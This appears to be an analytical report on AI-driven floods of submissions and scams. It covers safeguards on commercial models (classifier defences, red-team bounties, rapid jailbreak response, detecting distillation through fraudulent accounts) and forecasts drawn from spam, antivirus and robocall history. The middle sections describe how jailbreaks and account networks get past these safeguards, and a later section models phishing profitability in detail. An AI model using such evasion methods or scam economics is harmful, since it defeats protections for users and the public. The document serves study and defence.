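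arXiv chose vouching. Until January 2026 a university email address was generally enough to let a newcomer post. Since the 21st of that month, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Jones (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs the site's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish. *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route for people who have already co-authored a paper on the site and have an institutional address.

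That leaves out people who work alone. According to *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher raised this with arXiv, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have counted how many competent newcomers the rule has stopped. A dishonest author can also ask a friend for an endorsement, so the rule's protection depends on whether endorsers risk anything by vouching for a bad paper.

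Other magazines limit the number of submissions. Strange Horizons opened three times in 2025, with limits of 1,000, 300 and 500 stories, and advised authors to submit promptly. A limit protects editors' time but not honest writers' chances of being read. If 40% of the first 1,000 stories are machine-written, only 600 places remain for everyone else, and software can submit faster than people. Clarke expected limited submission periods to bring only short-lived relief. Closing altogether shuts everyone out. That was tolerable at curl for a month because flaws could wait, but if a magazine closed, new writers would lose a market.

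Software that sorts submissions can do less harm if a person makes the final decision. In the example of 100 security reports, suppose the software removes 80% of the worthless ones. The volunteers then spend 23.5 hours reviewing instead of 100, but they lose the 10% of valid reports that it also removes. Clarke avoids that loss by reading everything his program flags. Authors whose stories are wrongly flagged wait longer, between a few hours and two weeks, and the magazine has published some of those stories. Clarke says the extra queue has added substantially to his work.

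Leaving the judgement of submissions to AI has worked less well. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written peer reviews at Organization Science were narrower than human ones, focusing more on theory and less on data.

In their 2026 essay *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that these institutions had always relied on the difficulty of writing to limit what they received. They doubt that any editor or software can keep distinguishing human from machine writing, and expect publications that want only human work to restrict themselves to authors they trust. Clarkesworld has avoided this restriction for more than three years, but only through constant effort. Curl no longer needs to distinguish human from machine writing, because a valid report is useful whoever or whatever wrote it.

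In the essay, Schneier and Sanders welcome AI for giving everyone the help with letters and applications that wealthy people could always hire. They object to fraud, such as a lobbying group passing off many generated letters as the opinions of separate citizens. The broadband campaign did this in 2017 with templates. But at Organization Science, the authors most likely to use AI for writing were newcomers and teams at institutions outside the English-speaking countries, and using it did not improve their chances. Gartenberg and colleagues think it may have reduced them.

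## Mass misuse of AI services, 2023–2026

Anyone who uses a commercial language model to write scams, fake bug reports or malware has to send each request to the company that runs it, and the company can refuse. In some ways the company is better placed than a mail provider, because it sees both the request and the answer and usually knows how the customer pays. Its safeguards also stay on its own servers, so attackers can test them but cannot take them apart the way researchers took apart the Mutation Engine.

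Attackers can still produce variants for almost nothing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around that training with specially worded requests, called jailbreaks, and they find gaps in safeguards by rewording requests automatically. They can also spread their requests over thousands of accounts so that each account's usage looks like that of a small customer.

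### Classifiers that read the conversation

In January 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a safeguard that works much like a spam filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two smaller classifiers to run alongside the main model. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

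The training examples come from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. Its rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden content, and software translates and rewords them, so the defender, like the attacker, generates variants.

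The researchers worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions. If each of ten questions had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, the amateur would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time.

They first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which also handled curl's bounty. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the best participant got fully detailed answers to six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so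 the result is weak evidence of how well a safeguard acceptable to customers would perform.

An improved version of the classifiers interfered much less with ordinary use. In an automated test on chemical weapons, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they caused 19 extra refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nobody attacked this version by hand in the study, so the 5% figure applies to a fixed collection of attacks, not to attackers who could adapt.

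The company's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reported that attackers had found weaknesses in the design, partly because the second classifier read answers without the requests that prompted them. The paper compared that design with three replacements. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

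| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Same, but the first check reads the main model's internal activity | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

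The last two designs save computation as antivirus scanners did when they reserved longer emulation for suspicious files. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so it adds almost no computation, and it passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a more demanding classifier. If the older design added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, the final one adds less than 1%.

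The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on security. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and much effort. The 0.05% refusal rate is about the share of wanted mail that Google said Gmail misfiled in 2015, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

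Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult science questions using two disguises like those attackers had used. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A spammer who garbles a word to fool a filter likewise makes the advertisement harder to read. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that degrade the answers less.

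### Learning from one example

Antivirus companies never expected to stop every new virus, and relied on sending out signatures quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed the same approach for jailbreaks, because attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest safeguards within hours of their release. Their best method works as follows:

1. The company notices a successful jailbreak.
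2. A language model writes similar requests on other forbidden subjects, up to 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
3. The company trains its classifier on these variants together with harmless requests.
4. It adjusts the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The researchers tested this on six types of jailbreak and three models. After the classifier had seen one example of each type, new attacks of the same type succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. Training on the generated variants as well as the original examples cut the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%.

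A model also wrote text patterns to search for, much like signatures. The patterns worked well against the original types of attack but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones.

The researchers had prepared the altered versions in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method could design jailbreaks to exploit it, so the study, like Lowd and Meek's on spam filters, leaves open whether defenders can keep updating faster than attackers adapt. The company also has to notice the first successful attack. The method suits misuse in which each success does little harm. Letting through a few fraudulent emails before an update is tolerable, but giving one complete answer about a weapon might not be.

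Three of the same researchers, Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, also worked on Anthropic's classifiers, which apply part of the idea before any attack occurs. Sharma and colleagues found that training on more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers. Bounties can bring in new jailbreaks that Anthropic might otherwise miss.

### Thousands of accounts

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time does little to stop misuse made up of individually harmless requests. The clearest case is distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems.

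In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. The individual requests were also unremarkable, and one typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst.

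The accounts were identifiable by the patterns they shared. Hundreds of them sent variations of a prompt like that one tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic says technical details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The company now uses software to look for coordinated accounts, as mail providers looked for spam campaigns that changed their wording but kept the same infrastructure.

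Bans alone did not stop the traffic. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

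Banning an account raises the attacker's costs, as losing a domain did for spammers. If an account costs $1 to set up (an invented price) and delivers 670 exchanges, setup costs about 0.15 cents per exchange. An identity check that raised the price to $50 would bring that to about 7.5 cents, or $1.2 million for all 24,000 accounts. That would deter most fraudsters, but a company developing a leading AI model could afford it, and every honest customer would face the same check. Anthropic tightened verification in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where it found the most abuse.

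No company can see all of a network that uses several providers, so Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI had its own evidence, according to Just Security, and told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American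 models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also said that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out the cost of data obtained this way.

The agencies advised AI companies to look for new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately and for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommended quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. A customer who learned of this could switch to another account, much as spammers tested whether their messages reached the inbox. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way to know. By contrast, a person can check a spam folder for a missing message.

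China's foreign ministry called the US distillation claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the commerce ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

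The two governments agree that distillation is common. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. The dispute is over whether the Chinese companies used deception on a large scale and how much they gained from it.

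The most detailed public evidence of the distillation campaigns comes from the American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. Its examples are openly published and much smaller. In one, university researchers turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples. The advisory says that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but does not say that it ordered them.

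A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Nobody has published a comparison that could settle this, such as the same model trained with and without the disputed data.

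### Models that anyone can download

All these defences require the attacker to use the company's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. The developer then cannot ban users, read their requests, or force them to keep a classifier on or install an update.

So far these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, so anyone could download a model that scored about as well as the best closed model available at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,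 was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag on its general index has averaged 4 months since January 2026. Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity, the skill most relevant to intrusions and malware, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on the private tests are probably a better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

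Safeguards on closed models delay a misuser who needs a particular skill by roughly three to ten months, after which an open-weight model may do the job. The delay helps if defenders use it to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws with the stronger closed model. Running a very large open-weight model also requires powerful machines, and a cloud provider that rents them out can close a misuser's account. But the provider would have to learn of the misuse without seeing the model's requests and answers, which need not pass through any service it monitors.

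Weak account controls at closed-model companies may also shorten the delay. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If so, requests that Anthropic failed to block helped produce a model that it cannot restrict. The Trump administration has objected to the covert copying but generally supports open-weight models, according to Axios.

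## Forecasting AI volume attacks from these histories

Forecasts about spam and malware have a poor record. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved". CBS News' *Gates* describes the three methods he had in mind: CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles, and a system in which recipients would set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if a message was unwanted. Gates expected the third to become dominant.

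### Two forecasts that failed

None of the three became a general requirement for sending email. The November 2006 blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* complained that botnets had made IP address checks almost irrelevant. When Gates spoke, the filtering company Brightmail put spam at about 60% of all email, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. Microsoft later put it at 97%, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

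When spam is 60% of email, 1.5 spam messages arrive for every wanted one. At 97%, about 32 do, roughly 22 times as many. A filter that kept missing the same fraction would have let through 22 times as much spam per wanted message, but filters improved. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* reported that spam still used a lot of bandwidth and storage, but that people with modern filters saw much less of it. A Microsoft spokesman had made a milder forecast than Gates, that spam would be "almost an afterthought". This came true for many email users because of filters and reputation, not payment.

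In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus software "is dead" and estimated that it caught only about 45% of attacks. Hackett (2014) reported in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* that antivirus products still brought in more than 40% of Symantec's revenue, and that Dye soon explained that "the era of antivirus-only is over".

A scanner that catches 45% of attacks is inadequate as the only defence, but it can be valuable as the cheapest of several. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks and its analysts must handle each one the scanner misses. They handle 550 with the scanner and 1,000 without it, which is 82% more work. Antivirus companies kept the scanner and added reputation and behavioural detection, so the product survived after signatures alone were no longer enough.

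Gates and Dye both conflated the volume of attacks, the harm that gets through and the cost of defence, which can move in opposite directions. For example, The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that text messages were the most commonly reported way scammers made contact, but social media accounted for the largest reported losses. A forecast that "AI scams will explode" could be right about the number of messages and wrong about losses, or the reverse.

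### A worked forecast

To use the profit formula, a forecaster has to state each quantity separately. For example, an operator might use a language model to research a million people and send each a personal email with a link to a request for money. The success rate r is then the share of recipients who click multiplied by the share of clickers who pay.

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each term. Most come from the spam and phishing measurements described earlier. The middle and high payments are average losses among people who reported losing money to text scams and phone scams. The text scam figure comes from Murray, Tracy and Mela's *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (2025), and the phone scam figure comes from WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

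| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reaches the inbox (d) | 0.0068% (Storm's spam at Gmail, 2008) | 0.1% (Google says it stops over 99.9%) | 99.97% (AI-personalised emails at a German university) |
| Share who click | 3.2% (generic AI email) | 10.4% (AI-personalised email) | 24.2% (a researcher's own emails) |
| Share of clickers who pay | 0.27% (Storm's pharmacy) | 2.2% (fake antivirus warnings) | 8.3% (Storm's postcards, which cost nothing to open) |
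| Income per payment (m) | $70 (fake antivirus) | $1,452 (text scams, 2025) | $3,973 (phone scams, 2026) |
| Cost per email (c) | 0.3 cents (assumed) | 3 cents (the same university experiment) | 8 cents (adds an assumed 50-cent conversation with every clicker) |

With every term at its middle value, 1,000 of the million emails arrive, 104 people click and about 2.3 pay. The operator spends $30,000 and takes in $3,322, or 11 cents per dollar spent. The next table changes one term at a time.

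| Term changed | Return per dollar at its low value | Return per dollar at its high value | Ratio of high value to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reaches the inbox | $0.008 | $111 | about 15,000 |
| Income per payment | $0.005 | $0.30 | 57 |
| Share of clickers who pay | $0.01 | $0.42 | 31 |
| Cost per email | $1.11 | $0.04 | 27 |
| Share who click | $0.03 | $0.26 | 8 |

Returns are about five billion times higher when every value is favourable than when every value is unfavourable, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. If the five terms varied independently, the share of emails reaching the inbox would account for about two-thirds of the variance in returns on a logarithmic scale. The persuasiveness of the email, which gets most of the attention in discussions of AI phishing, would contribute least.

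The campaign breaks even when 0.9% of its emails arrive. That is nine times the middle value and about a hundredth of what the university's filter let through. The middle value is based on treating personalised emails like ordinary bulk spam, which probably favours the defender. The high value comes from fewer than 4,000 emails, and nobody seems to have measured a campaign of a million.

Generic AI-written email does better in this calculation. At the 2008 bulk price of $80 per million and the 6.8% click rate of the university's generic AI email, a million emails would yield $2,172 with the same filter and the same victims, or about $27 per dollar spent. The formula predicts that mass mailings will use AI for wording and otherwise keep the old method, while personalised email will stay in small batches or go to companies that can make large payments. Employees' phishing reports from late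 2025 fit the prediction about mass mailings, since the AI-marked messages were mostly polished versions of familiar bulk ones.

The payment figures are the least reliable. People pay $70 more readily than $1,452, so the 2.2% payment rate for fake antivirus software is probably too high for the larger sum. The averages also come only from victims who reported a loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, cites research in which only 4.8% of people defrauded complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. People who lost more were probably likelier to complain, which would raise the averages.

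### How long an evasion lasts

The share of emails that reaches the inbox also changes over time. A new trick may get nearly everything through until defenders respond. Suppose the operator sends the same number of emails every day for a year, and all of them get through on three days but only 0.1% on the others. The average for the year is 0.92%, just enough to break even. A sensible operator would send most of the emails during those three days and make a large profit, so a forecast needs an estimate of how long defenders take to respond to a new trick.

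Defenses usually adapted quickly to new variants of a known trick. Blocklists caught many of the Storm botnet's machines within hours, and a word filter could learn a misspelling from a few reports. Defenses took much longer to adapt to a new method.

| New method of attack | Answer | Lag in months | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written stories sent to Clarkesworld, February 2023 | Sorting program and a separate queue, March 2023 | 1 | One magazine |
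| Invented bug reports, which curl's developers called overwhelming in May 2025 | End of payments, January 2026 | 8 | One project |
| Hijacked Gmail accounts, from about 2010 | Google brings them under control | 30 | One mail provider |
| Storm's server-side polymorphism, early 2007 | Symantec's file reputation reaches 120 million people by September 2010 | at most 44 | One antivirus company |
| Mutation Engine, January 1992 | Generic decryption in several scanners by January 1997 | at most 60 | Each antivirus company |
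| Forged senders, with SPF available from 2003 | Google requires bulk senders to authenticate, February 2024 | about 240 | Nearly everyone who sends bulk mail |

The dates are rough, and the list understates the typical lag because it covers only cases where somebody found an answer. Some partial answers also came sooner, such as the detectors that companies shipped for the Mutation Engine itself. Even so, the lag rose with the number of organisations that had to change. A magazine could act within weeks, while a rule that applied to everyone took two decades. On this record, a forecaster might allow a year for an institution with its own submission form to respond to a new AI-driven flood, two to five years for a large platform, and five years or more for a standard that competing companies must share. AI may shorten the time needed to write software, but it does less to speed up its installation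 across thousands of companies.

### Where attackers went next

When defenders closed one route, attackers usually moved to a less defended one. Spammers switched from new accounts to hijacked ones, and intruders switched from malware to stolen passwords. When card payments became difficult, fraudsters shifted partly to ransomware paid in Bitcoin. A drop in attacks on the defended route is therefore weak evidence that total harm has fallen.

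Reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) gives losses of $1.1 billion for phone calls, $639 million for text messages and $569 million for email, the channel with the most developed filters. Scammers on social media can buy ads targeted by age or interest, using the platform's own delivery system instead of evading a filter. The FTC figures don't prove that scammers left email, since people also spent more time on social media and reported losses of all kinds grew.

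When one channel becomes harder to attack, attackers are likely to move to one that delivers strangers' messages by default and where nobody keeps a shared record of senders.

Whether a defence lasted depended partly on what it examined. Reputation and generic decryption ignored what varied between copies. They also worked for the first company to adopt them and kept false positives low enough that customers left them switched on. Closing merchant accounts also ignored this variation, but it worked only as long as brand owners kept complaining.

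### Robocalls

Email and antivirus software are the best-documented cases partly because both survived, so a forecast drawn only from them is likely to underestimate the danger. Usenet and the telephone are counterexamples. The telephone is more relevant today because it is still in heavy use and its defenders adopted the sender-identity approach that had helped email.

A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as appointment reminders, but scammers use them too and often display a false number so that the call seems local or official. Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls in 2019, and from 2021 phone companies had to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telecommunications regulator, explains how it works:

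1. The company that puts the call on the network creates a digital signature covering the caller's number and its own name.
2. It adds a grade of A, B or C for how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
3. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

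This resembles DKIM for email, except that the sender's phone company signs instead of the sender's domain. But the signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so it can be lost if any part of the route uses an older network.

The results depend on what one counts. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) provides the table's figures for complaints about unwanted calls. The table's estimates of all robocalls, including legal ones, come from the call-blocking company YouMail. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, published the 2019 estimate. Those up to 2025 appear in Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, and the latest is in ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026).

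| Period | Complaints (year to September) | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 58.5 billion |
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 50–55 billion |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 52.5 billion |
| 12 months to July 2026 | | 48.7 billion |

Complaints fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024 while the number of robocalls hardly changed. Some people may have stopped complaining, and the FTC does not verify complaints. Unwanted calls also rose and fell while the total stayed steady. Murray and colleagues at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund report that scam and telemarketing calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In July 2026 there were 2.13 billion, about the 2024 average. The average reported loss per phone-scam victim rose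 from $3,690 in the first half of 2025 to $3,973 in the first half of 2026. YouMail's chief executive told AARP that enforcement had removed some of the largest callers and that scammers were now "getting highly targeted".

Five years after the requirement began, only 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, a record high, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, a company that sells signing software. Scammers can use phone companies that do not sign calls. In the first half of 2025, 84% of calls between the largest carriers carried a verified signature, compared with about 21% of those from smaller ones, according to TNS (2025), another vendor.

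A signature is also weak evidence that the caller is honest. TransNexus found that 1.6% of calls with an A grade were robocalls, half the rate for all calls. Among the ten companies whose signed calls included the largest share of robocalls, 71% of calls carried an A. The caller often pays the company that gives the grade, and a dishonest company can give its customers higher grades than they deserve. Authentication had the same weakness in email, but Gmail could also use its users' verdicts on each domain, while a phone company has to judge a call before anyone has heard it.

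Regulators have turned to cutting off companies that carry illegal calls. In August 2025 the FCC barred 1,203 of them from passing calls to other American networks because their filings were deficient. In May 2026 it proposed stricter conditions for an A grade and an end to several exemptions. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that on 19 November the FCC voted to deny several Chinese telecommunications companies direct access to American phone numbers. Disconnecting a company takes a supplier away from callers, as disconnecting McColo did for spammers, and YouMail's figures will show how quickly callers find new ones.

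The telephone has meanwhile become somewhat less useful. Alex Algard, chief executive of the call-screening company Hiya, told Telecompetitor that people are "answering fewer calls and missing the ones that matter". Hiya sells a remedy, but WJR also advised its listeners not to answer unknown callers, a filter that blocks a great many legitimate calls too.

Email and antivirus defenses kept most harm away from users with tolerable drawbacks, Usenet failed, and the telephone still works but with large losses. Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, but a forecaster who considered all four would be much less confident that defenses will hold than one who considered only email and antivirus software. The telephone is probably the closer precedent for a channel that many competing companies run together.

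### Differences that could break the precedent

**Higher success per attempt.** Storm sent 12.4 million messages per sale. With the middle values above, 5,000 delivered emails would cost $150 and bring in 11 victims and about $16,600. Reputation systems would have little sending history for a campaign that small, so evidence from floods may not apply. But the operator has to keep finding new senders to repeat the campaign, and 11 victims a day would generate complaints.

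American police data suggest that AI-related scams may take larger sums per victim. The FBI's first count of these scams listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The average loss was about $39,900 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all internet crime complaints. The gap may reflect the type of fraud more than the use of AI, because investment fraud, the costliest category in figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), involves large sums with or without AI. Victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

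**Adaptation within a conversation.** Spammers changed their templates between campaigns, and filters learned from reports of the previous one. A language model can change its approach after every reply, so one victim's report may not help identify the next conversation. This would seriously weaken defences that compare wording. Defences that track accounts and payments would be less affected, because a scammer who tries five stories on one person still needs somewhere to receive the money. Long conversations also leave more evidence than a single email, but platforms can't read them on encrypted services, and the victim may report the scam only after paying.

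Pressure on card payments worked because sellers depended on a few banks, but cryptocurrency payments need no acquiring bank, and nobody can reverse them. In 2025, $11.37 billion of the $20.88 billion in losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Losses averaged about $62,600 across those 181,565 complaints, compared with $11,500 for the rest.

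Defenders can still disrupt payments, because most victims begin with money in an ordinary bank account and must buy the cryptocurrency somewhere. For example, banks and exchanges could delay a customer's first large purchase. But this would also delay honest buyers, and banks and exchanges would have to act before the transfer, whereas brand owners could take their time complaining about a merchant account. Of the differences considered here, the move to cryptocurrency weakens the precedent most, because it undermines the defence that depended least on recognising an attack.

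Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by three to ten months. Because attackers can download them, they undermine any forecast that relies on AI companies' safeguards for longer than that. They affect the comparison with spam and viruses much less, because virus writers and botnet operators also ran their own software, out of defenders' control.

Defenders can now use AI too, so the history of spam and viruses could be too pessimistic a guide. A model that reads as well as a person would remove much of the work of reviewing strangers' submissions, but running it on everything would be expensive. Gmail blocks roughly 14.4 billion messages a day. If a model could judge each one for a tenth of a cent (an assumed price), checking them all would cost about $5.3 billion a year, and checking the most doubtful 1% would cost $53 million. Mail providers would therefore use such models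 only after cheaper checks had removed the easy cases. Attackers can also buy the same model and test their messages on it before sending them.

### Indicators

The forecast should change as new figures appear. The table lists measurements that somebody publishes regularly, with the movement that would matter most.

| Indicator | Latest value | Publisher | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
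| Reported losses to scams that began by email | $569 million in 2025 | FTC, yearly | A sharp rise would suggest that AI messages are getting past mail filters |
| Reported losses to scams that began on social media | $2.1 billion in 2025 | FTC, yearly | A fall without a rise elsewhere would be evidence against displacement |
| Robocalls among calls with an A grade | 1.6% in August 2026 | TransNexus, monthly | A steady fall would suggest that stricter signing rules work |
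| Telemarketing and suspected scam calls | 2.13 billion in July 2026 | YouMail, monthly | A lasting fall after the FCC's disconnections would favour pressure on suppliers |
| AI-related complaints to the FBI | 22,364 in 2025 | IC3, yearly | Faster growth than other complaints would suggest higher success per attempt |
| Cryptocurrency's share of losses reported to the FBI | 54% in 2025 | IC3, yearly | A fall would suggest that banks and exchanges can still block payments |
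| Share of curl's security reports that prove valid | 15–16% in early 2026 | Curl's lead developer, irregularly | A fall would mean that plausible but worthless reports are outrunning review |
| Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones | 3 to 10 months, depending on the test | Epoch AI and Sebastian Raschka | A shorter lag would leave less time to prepare |

Surveys can count victims who never file complaints. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (June 2026) found that 17% of American adults had at some point lost money to a scam. Because the survey samples all adults, a rise in that figure could not come from victims becoming more willing to contact the authorities.

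The table lacks the most useful number for the worked forecast, which is the share of AI-personalised email that gets through. Mail providers publish the share of all spam they stop, but none seems to publish this figure or how it changes as a campaign grows. Sending 100,000 such messages to consenting recipients at several providers could show whether the figure is nearer 0.1% or 100%, and so whether the campaign would be profitable.
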